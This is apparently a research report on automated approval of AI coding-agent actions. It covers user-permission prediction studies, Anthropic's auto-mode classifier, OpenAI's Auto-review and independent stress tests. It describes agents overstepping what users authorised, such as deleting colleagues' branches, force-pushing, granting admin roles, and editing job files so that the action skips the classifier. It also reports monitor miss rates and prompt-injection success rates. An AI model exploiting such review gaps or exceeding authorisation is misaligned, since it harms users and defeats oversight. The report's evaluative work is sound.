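| False-negative rate | 100% (30 of 30) | 20% (6 of 30) |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 6.2% (60 of 970) |

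The false-negative rate is the share of unacceptable actions that a reviewer allows, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. In this example, an action counts as unacceptable if the operator refused it. The second model is less accurate overall, but it is the only one that blocks any actions. Of the 84 actions it blocks, 60 are acceptable. Because the operator refused only 30 actions in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the model's false-negative rate is wide, from about 8% to 39%.

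A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, the operator should approve about 90% of the requests to which the model gives a 90% chance of approval. Calibration lets a developer choose how high that chance must be before the model acts without consulting the operator. But calibration isn't enough by itself, because if an operator approves 97% of requests, a model that gives every request a 97% chance of approval is perfectly calibrated and still can't distinguish the requests the operator would approve from those the operator would reject.

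People don't always repeat their own answers either. Researchers measure this by asking the same questions again, often weeks later, and they use the share of matching answers as a ceiling for predictions. It is only a rough ceiling. Suppose an operator approves a certain kind of request 90% of the time, at random. Two of their answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a model that always predicts approval is right 90% of the time. In general, if someone's yes-or-no answers vary at random and match with probability *c*, the best possible accuracy lies between *c* and

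(1 + √(2*c* − 1))/2.

If an operator's self-agreement rate *c* is 0.82, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is between 82% and 90%. Self-agreement also measures only how stable the operator's choices are. An operator who approves everything out of habit has perfect self-agreement, and a model that reaches the ceiling for that operator will have learned to approve everything.

### Predicting what a user would let an agent share

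The most direct evidence comes from a study of data sharing. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. The assistant proposed passing data to a tool, such as a social security number to a tax program. Participants could tell it to always share the data, never share it, or share or withhold it just once and ask again next time.

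The researchers' predictor combines two methods. Collaborative filtering first predicts a user's decisions from those of people who made similar decisions in the past. A language model then receives the most confident of these predictions, the user's own past decisions, and some facts about the user, such as their age range and how much they value privacy. It returns a verdict and a confidence score.

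The test used 7,563 decisions by 181 people, who allowed sharing in 5,244 of them. Always predicting "allow" would therefore be right 69.3% of the time.

| Predictor | Accuracy | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Model without past decisions | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| Model with decisions from 1–4 earlier tasks | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
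| Model with decisions from 4–16 earlier tasks | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Wu and colleagues count sharing as the positive outcome, so their names for the two error rates are reversed. Without past decisions, the model is less accurate than a rule that always allows, although it correctly predicts most refusals. It improves a great deal when given a few past decisions.

Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model answered only the 25.9% of requests it was most confident about, but the user would have to decide the rest. A developer would also want the false-negative rate for the confident cases, because a model may be confident mostly about requests that nearly everyone approves.

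An operator who rarely refuses would notice the errors more than these participants, who refused 31% of the time. If the model's error rates stayed the same for an operator who refuses 30 of 1,000 requests, the model would miss about 5 of those refusals and block about 144 requests the operator would have approved.

The 85.1% also comes from the easier part of the data. Wu and colleagues kept only the "always" and "never" answers, which participants gave to about 45% of requests on average. For the rest, participants wanted the assistant to ask again. People were presumably more decided about the requests that were kept.

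The model's accuracy varied widely between users, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. For one user, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was right 49% of the time. The model was also least accurate on the topics where people disagree most. It was always right about hobbies and fitness goals but only 59.1% accurate on payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the requests that users had allowed.

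Participants made mistakes that a good predictor would copy. When the assistant asked for data that the task didn't need, participants who wrongly believed it was needed shared it 78% of the time.

### Matching the majority and matching one person

A model can be good at predicting what most people would decide and much worse at predicting what a particular person would decide. If 60% of users would refuse a request, a model that predicts refusal for everyone matches the majority but is wrong about 40% of individuals.

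*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict majority and individual choices about smartphone permissions, such as whether a taxi app may use the microphone. The researchers collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people in Britain and the United States. Six models given no information about the user matched the majority on 75–86% of the 111 tasks. Two of them matched 66–67% of individual users' decisions.

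Participants had also spent about eight minutes describing their preferences in their own words. Adding these descriptions to the prompt raised average agreement to about 70% for both models, but the effect varied widely. Agreement rose by 55 percentage points for one participant and fell by 33 for another. With the descriptions included, GPT-4o's agreement with individual participants ranged from 22% to 100%.

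The statement mostly made GPT-4o stricter, though someone who writes that they care about privacy may still want the taxi app to work. Going by the published totals, the model's false-negative rate fell from about 29% to 19%, while its false-positive rate rose from about 39% to 43%.

Groschupp and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidence was related to how much users agreed. GPT-4o was more confident on tasks where more users made the same choice, with a correlation of 0.51, but for GPT-4.1 the correlation was −0.02. Developers therefore have to test for each model whether a confidence threshold will pick out the contentious requests.

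Afterwards, the researchers showed participants some of the model's decisions and the reasons for them. In 611 cases where the model and the participant had disagreed about whether to allow a request, participants accepted the model's choice 49% of the time and rejected it 42% of the time. They were more willing to accept a decision that was stricter than their own (up to 65%) than one that was more permissive (27%). Persuasion may explain some of this, since participants read an argument for the model's choice but none for their own. Still, if users change many of their first answers when they reconsider, agreement with those answers is a poor measure of how well a model represents them.

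Some automated reviewers don't model the individual. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an automated reviewer allowed the same 8 of an agent's 18 actions for every participant and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. A reviewer like this can detect that a task requires booking a ride to the airport, but it can't predict that a particular person would want to be asked first.

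### What the model has to know about the person

Background information and general attitudes help little in predicting a person's choices. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models facts about 1,000 people and had the models predict 9,400 of those people's answers about sharing data with AI systems. The answers came from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The models didn't see any of a person's earlier decisions about data sharing.

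With no information about the person, the models' average accuracy was about 35%. Telling the models about the person's experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy raised the average to only 38.6%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 40.4%. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so these figures aren't comparable with accuracy on yes-or-no decisions. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference, which suggests that a lack of information about the person limited accuracy.

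Stated attitudes alone were often worse predictors than experience alone. People who say they worry about privacy often share their data anyway. The models also did worst on people with a lot of AI experience, at about 37% versus 42% for the best-predicted group. If this carries over to agents, the people who use them most may be the hardest to predict from a profile.

A person's past decisions help more. Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, turned each person's earlier answers into a short written description. A language model drafted five versions, and a second model used each one to predict those earlier answers. The system kept the best version, corrected it where its predictions were wrong, and repeated the process for up to three rounds. The descriptions predicted new answers about as well as the full record of earlier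 answers did and were up to 20 times shorter. An operator could realistically read and correct such a description, which is hard to do with a long log.

Across five surveys, giving a model a person's past answers raised its accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points over a model that knew nothing about the person. The highest accuracy, 87%, came from a survey about smart home assistants. Each person answered about 144 questions with the same structure, so the test questions closely resembled ones the model had already seen answered. The researchers also dropped neutral answers. Accuracy was about 65–70% on three Pew Research Center surveys, which had more varied questions and more answers to choose from.

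Two of the smart-home questions show how much the model's accuracy depends on whether people agree. The model correctly predicted 50 of 54 people's views on letting an entertainment service see their thermostat history, but 47 of the 54 found it unacceptable, so predicting "unacceptable" for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. The model was right for 41 of 58 people on whether a health service could see how long they slept, which depends more on what each person values.

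*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) describes ARIEL, a system that checks whether a user's earlier decisions settle a new request, and asks the user if they don't. For example, a user who has shared their passport number with a travel service has arguably already agreed to share their date of birth with it. This approach gives the user a reason they can inspect.

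### Simulated survey respondents

Social scientists have built simulations of individuals that try to predict a person's answers on almost any subject. These show how much a model can learn from a detailed record of a person, but they mostly predict opinions rather than decisions about what an agent may do.

The best-known study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which the researchers have since revised using Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also filled in surveys, then answered the test questions again two weeks later. The table gives the share of answers each method predicted correctly on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

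| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions, with interview and survey | 75.2% |
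| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race and politics were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the participants' own consistency. A randomly chosen fifth of the interview gave 67.1% accuracy, almost as high as the whole interview, so an operator might not need to answer two hours of questions.

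Writers often quote 85% accuracy from the study's first version. That figure was accuracy divided by the participants' self-agreement, so fewer than 85% of the predictions were right. The division raises every method's score. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 59.3/79.5, or 75%, without using any information about the individual.

The simulations failed on the part of the study closest to real decisions, in which participants played five economic games for money, choosing for example how much to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with both interview and survey was off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated people were too inclined to maximise their earnings. What people said about themselves predicted their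 opinions much better than their choices with money at stake, so an operator model built from an interview alone may predict choices poorly.

Other teams call such simulations "digital twins". *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset for building them, with more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Across 17 tasks that participants repeated, their average agreement with their own earlier answers was 81.7%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the resulting twins were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the participants' agreement with themselves.

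Accuracy on numerical scales can also be misleading because twins can score well without capturing any differences between people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tested the Twin-2K-500 twins in 19 pre-registered studies, defines accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. Suppose five people answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and every twin answers 4. The average error is 1.2 and the range is 6, so the twins are 80% accurate, even though their answers can't be used to tell who answered what. The paper therefore also measures the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the twins reproduce the differences between people.

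In a related check, Park and colleagues compared each simulation with the person it simulated and with a generic simulation that had no information about that person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person only 61%. Those based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73%. A developer could easily run the same check on an operator model. If the model's verdicts match a general-purpose reviewer's more often than they match the operator's, it has learned little about the operator.

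### Chess players

Chess provides long records of real choices by individual players. The Maia models predict the moves of typical human players at a given level instead of the best moves. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) reports that adapting such a model to one player's games raised accuracy by 4–5 percentage points over the best general Maia model for that player. Given a sample of one player's games, the adapted models could also identify that player among 400 almost perfectly.

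Identifying a person is easier than predicting their next choice, because small differences add up over many choices. Suppose a model of one player gives each of that player's moves a probability of 0.55, and a model of another player gives each of the same moves a probability of 0.50. After 100 moves, the odds in favour of the right player have grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, even though the two models make almost the same prediction about any one move. An operator model could likewise capture a user's style well enough to identify them and still be wrong about whether they would approve a particular deletion.

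Recent general models of chess players still miss many moves. *Amadeus* (2026) gives the accuracy of the Maia-3 models as 57.1%. That is far better than chance, since a typical position offers dozens of legal moves, and many misses are harmless because another move was just as good. But a chess model sees the same board as the player, whereas an operator model often lacks facts the operator knows.

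*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) addresses the shortage of data on new players. Its system first matches a new player to known players with similar habits, then adjusts to the new player's own games. Data on new users of an agent is also scarce. Collaborative filtering helped with this in the data-sharing study, but only for users who resembled others in the dataset.

### New kinds of question

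Most of these predictors did best on questions like the ones they had already seen. In the data-sharing study, only the language model could predict choices about a type of data that nobody in the dataset had decided on, because collaborative filtering had no earlier decisions to work from. This matters because an agent regularly proposes things its user has never considered.

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt at a model of human choice that carries over to new situations. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built it by fine-tuning a language model on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. It predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure, and on some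 new kinds of task.

Critics dispute what Centaur's predictions show about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose and could fit almost any data with regular patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system can match human outputs through a process quite unlike human thought.

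An operator model doesn't need to think like the operator if its predictions are right, so this criticism matters less for oversight than for psychology. It still matters for new cases, because a pattern in past choices may stop holding when the situation changes, whereas a psychological theory gives some reason to expect the same behaviour. The tests on altered experiments are evidence that Centaur's patterns hold up to some extent, but they cover how people in general behave in short, well-defined experiments. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, researchers using a newer benchmark, Psych-201, found that telling an ordinary chat model whom to imitate didn't improve its predictions of individuals. They also found that the training that turns a language model into an assistant makes it less like people.

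For coding agents, learning from a user's approvals and refusals is still mostly a proposal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists it as a direction for research and suggests that what the system learns should fade over time, unlike a permanent "always allow" setting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that their permission decisions depend on the task, the environment, the risk and how much the permission would cover. They also cared whether they could undo an action and find out afterwards what had happened. The data-sharing studies covered who wanted which data and for what purpose, so the prediction accuracy they reported may not carry over to commands that delete or overwrite files.

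## Approval models in coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added approval models to their coding agents. Both models follow a written policy about what the user authorised, and neither company describes training its model to copy users' clicks. Anthropic's version, auto mode, now makes the approval decisions that many users used to make themselves. It began as a research preview for Claude Code customers on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that auto mode would become the default for individual and Team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, terminal sessions in current versions start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has chosen another setting.

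### Which actions the classifier reviews

Anthropic calls its approval model the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent use a fixed list of tools, and write and edit files inside the project folder, without the classifier's review. The user can inspect and undo those edits later with version control, the software that keeps a project's history. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project.

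Users can reserve some decisions for themselves by writing rules that forbid an action or require a prompt, which auto mode applies before the classifier runs. Auto mode ignores some rules that allow actions, such as one that allows every command starting with "python". That rule would let the agent run any program it writes, so the classifier would never review the commands that could do the most damage. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules were this broad.

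### What the classifier knows

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't win approval by claiming, for instance, that the user already agreed. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as file contents and web pages, because they might contain hostile instructions.

The classifier therefore lacks some relevant facts. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing alternatives. When the classifier also received the explanations and results, it did worse on a test set of unauthorised actions. When it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it let the fewest dangerous ones through but blocked actions that users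 had plainly asked for.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unfinished work, the classifier now receives the current state of the repository, which holds the project's files and their history. Before the agent sends code to a server, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic made these additions after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier then missed 7% of those attacks, down from 12%.

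Each review has up to two stages. A fast filter first answers yes or no with a single token, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so Claude Code rarely needs the slower second stage.

### How the classifier reads the user's words

The policy has a fixed part and parts that users can edit. Under the fixed part, the classifier should judge an action by its effects. For example, if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should judge the program. The editable parts list which repositories and services to trust, which actions to block, and exceptions. The defaults include more than twenty blocking rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion, turning off logs, and changing shared resources that the agent didn't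 create. One default exception lets the agent install software that the project already lists.

The user can authorise most of the actions on the blocking list, so the hard part is deciding what counts as authorisation. The classifier should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Under the policy, the classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else. In another case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent picked a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

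An agent can also create apparent authorisation when it hands part of a task to a second agent. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything it made up would look like the user's request. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the second agent receives it.

The classifier blocks some actions whatever the user says. For example, Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to an untrusted outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

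The policy describes what Anthropic thinks a careful user would authorise, so the classifier's target is closer to the endorsement *e* than to the everyday verdict *v*. But Anthropic wrote most of the policy in advance, and the person responsible for the agent may never have read it. Unless that person edits the rules, the classifier's only evidence of what they want is what they have typed in the session.

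### When control returns to the user

A blocked agent usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. In an unattended run, it ends the process instead. If a technical failure prevents a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

Only blocks can return control to the user, so a mistaken approval never does. The KWIK learner could output "I don't know" and consult the operator, but the classifier has to either allow or block. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This is a drawback in the branch example, where asking "Do you mean only the ones on this machine?" would settle the matter in a few seconds.

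### The first published error rates

Anthropic published its first figures in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default has since changed to Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ. The table compares the fast filter alone with the full two-stage system.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
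|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The slower check reversed about 95% of the filter's false alarms on real calls. It also reversed about 11% of the filter's correct objections to overeager actions. Anthropic accepted more misses so that the agent's work would be interrupted far less often.

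The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, about 9 of which were missed, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The 10,000 harmless calls also came from Anthropic employees, who may write clearer instructions than most users.

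In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of changes waiting for review), and the agent proposes a force-push, a command that can overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier treats the user's request as permission for the force-push. In other cases, it treats the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the policy but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

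A classifier with better information about commands would still make this mistake, because it misjudges the scope of what the user meant. Approval of a similar action is especially hard to interpret. It helps predict the user's next click, since someone who allowed one force-push will probably allow another, but it doesn't show whether the user understood either of them.

Blocks alone aren't evidence of danger. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions contain at least one block, and Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But if each session had about 26 reviewed calls, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce blocks in the same share of sessions without any dangerous actions.

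Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic tested this in a study it published in August. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the coding agent in an environment prepared for the study. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The classifier then judged the same commands.

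The testers blocked 13.6% and the classifier blocked 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the testers gave the same verdict on 137 + 110 = 247 commands, or 23%. A developer who judged the classifier by this agreement would have rated it far below a model that approved everything, which would have scored 86%. But on these commands, a model that copied the testers' clicks more closely would have given worse protection. A perfect copy would have scored 100% and let through 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the classifier did.

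Adding the testers' verdicts to the classifier's would hardly have helped. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone.

Approval fatigue explains part of the testers' poor result. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and the testers who got that far may have been less careful to begin with. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so most of the problem existed before they could have tired. They may not have understood the commands, or they may have trusted the agent.

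These figures may not apply directly to ordinary users. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and a programmer who could lose a week of work might read the prompt more closely. But people who know they are taking part in an evaluation may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic, which sells auto mode, designed the study and published the results itself. Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's 0.4% false-positive rate suggests that it doesn't block everything, but that rate comes from different people doing different work months earlier. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems would have to be severe to reverse it.

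Data from ordinary use also suggest that people approve many prompts without much thought. By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. But they rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. Plans and commands aren't equally likely to need changes, and a user can reject a safe plan because they want something else, but the difference suggests that people exercise judgement when asked about the whole task. Answers about plans may be more useful than answers about commands for building an operator model, because they include thirteen times as many refusals for the same number of questions.

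A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For these users, the alternative to the classifier was often no review at all.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Unlike the testers, these users had real work at stake. But they chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The rates apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is across all sessions.

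### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The first independent evaluation was far less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode allowed 81% of unauthorised actions. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's purpose clear but left the exact target, scope or risk unclear. The requests covered deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. In some, the user named a single job, while in others the user said only that some old jobs "could use attention". For each request, the researchers used a fixed rule to decide which items the user had authorised, based on each item's owner, ticket number and environment.

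Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had already said that the classifier may allow risky actions when intent is ambiguous or context is missing. The test focused on these two situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Unauthorised actions | Allowed | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
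|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

File edits account for part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting stored data, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or data instead. Claude Code allows such edits without review if the file is in the project folder. Even if the classifier had missed only 17% of the actions it reviewed, these edits would have raised the overall miss rate to about 47%.

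The rest of the difference comes from harder cases. Anthropic's 52 actions were real occasions when the agent had gone too far by accident. Ji and colleagues placed authorised targets next to very similar unauthorised ones, such as branches with almost the same name but different owners. The classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches, so it often couldn't check who owned what. It missed 17 of the 22 unauthorised actions in the branch tasks, which involved no file edits.

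The classifier seemed better at noticing large operations than at checking permission. It missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a broad group, though the mix of tasks accounts for some of the difference. A single-target action, such as deleting a colleague's branch by name, can look routine. The classifier caught more unauthorised actions on production systems and other high-impact targets than on low-impact ones, but it also blocked more authorised actions (35% compared with 9%). Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

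Ji and colleagues say that their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two figures come from different kinds of work. A typical user shouldn't expect either rate. The stress test used simulated tools, one agent model and one run per request. A language model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they reviewed. The file edits may also matter less in practice, since changing a local list doesn't normally delete anything from a storage server. But in some projects files do control live systems, and there the exemption for edits is a real gap. The test took place in April, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about repositories.

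### Approving a command after seeing its effects

Even a reviewer that reads the user's words correctly may not be able to tell what a command does. For example, programmers often type "make clean" to delete files that their tools can easily regenerate. But the command follows instructions stored in the project, so it could also erase the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, an approval system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command in the workspace with no network access, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

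The researchers tested Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's classifier, keeping the same agent and approval model. On 682 tasks where an ordinary request could lead to harm, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. In one of these, the user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but Caper blocked it because the report showed the database shrinking.

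With no approval system, the harm rates were 19.7% and 71.6%. The comparison with auto mode is rough because those runs didn't use Claude Code. The tests also used models from other companies for both the agent and the classifier, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic ships.

Each task with hidden harm had a harmless twin that used the same request and command but a safe tool. In the researchers' own set-up, an approval model that read the full conversation but had no report of the effects blocked 62% of the harmless twins, while 18% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, these figures fell to 1% and 8%. When the model had to predict the effects instead, 4% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but it still blocked 62% of the twins. Predicting the effects made the model cautious about both kinds of task, and it could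 tell them apart well only when it was given the observed effects.

An operator's endorsement depends on the relevant facts. Caper supplies some that the user and the agent may both lack, but it can't supply all of them. It cuts off the network because it can't undo anything that happens on another machine. If an agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, the report would show an attempted connection, but not whose work would be lost. Wu, Chen and colleagues built both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, and ran each task only once.

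### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a permitted folder and run local commands without asking. It needs approval for anything further, such as using the network or editing files elsewhere. In Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second Codex agent reviews these approval requests in place of the user.

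*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 agent actions from use inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, who was therefore interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

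Like auto mode, Auto-review follows a written policy that users and organisations can edit. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, explains that the two systems differ in what they review and how much information their reviewers have.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Local shell commands | Mostly reviewed | Not reviewed if the sandbox permits them |
| Agent's visible explanations | Withheld from the reviewer | Included |
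| Results of earlier actions | Withheld from the reviewer | Included where relevant |
| Further checks by the reviewer | Specific facts about the repository | Read-only checks, which it rarely makes |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

Both reviewers work without the agent's private reasoning. Auto-review's access to earlier results should help it work out who owns a job or branch, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to influence the decision. Anthropic found that this extra material made its own classifier worse. OpenAI's reviewer uses a different model and policy, so the finding may not apply to it.

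In Auto-review, a user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action. The approval model receives the override but can still deny the retry if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. This rate isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 17% because the test cases were different. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The figure also doesn't cover harm inside the sandbox, where the agent could delete a user's unfinished work without review. Wu, Chen and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because it would never have received most of the harmful actions in their tests. Auto-review would receive a request to delete branches on a shared server, since that requires network access.

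Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products from Trajectory Labs, which tested 72 scenarios where a web page or other outside source contained hostile instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without any approval model, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without Auto-review was 19.03%, so Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how well the agents resist attacks than about which company has the better reviewer.

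OpenAI measures how much its reviewer inconveniences users by comparing the reviewer's decisions with theirs. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI employees had approved in March 2026. This is a sensible measure of convenience, but it counts every disagreement as friction. Trębacz and colleagues themselves report that users approve commands without fully understanding them, so the employees may have been wrong to approve some of the remaining 0.9%.

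## What the operator would endorse, and whether behaviour reveals it

To call an approval a mistake, a developer needs a standard other than the operator's click. One such standard is what the operator would endorse with the relevant facts and time to think. Hard cases need a stricter definition of endorsement, because what the operator would endorse can depend on which facts they get, who presents them and what they believed beforehand. The stricter definition has four conditions.

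1. The operator starts from the views they held before the AI system tried to influence them on the question.
2. They learn every fact that would change their answer.
3. They keep thinking for as long as more thought could change it.
4. They hear the arguments in a random order.

We write *e*(*s*, *a*) for the operator's answer under these conditions. Nobody can carry out this procedure in full, but it defines what a model of endorsement should predict.

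### Four operators

Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old branch on the shared server, and the branch holds the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work. The table gives made-up outputs for three models of each operator.

| Operator | Acts: would delete it by hand | Verdicts: would say yes if asked | Endorsement: would approve under the four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
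| Misinformed | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Persuaded by the agent | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Swayed by the order of arguments | 0.6 or 0.1 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 |

The tired user would put the job off until morning if left alone, but clicking yes takes no effort. A model that accurately predicts the user's verdicts would also become more permissive during the day, as Anthropic's testers did over a session, while a model of what the user would endorse would give the same answer at any hour.

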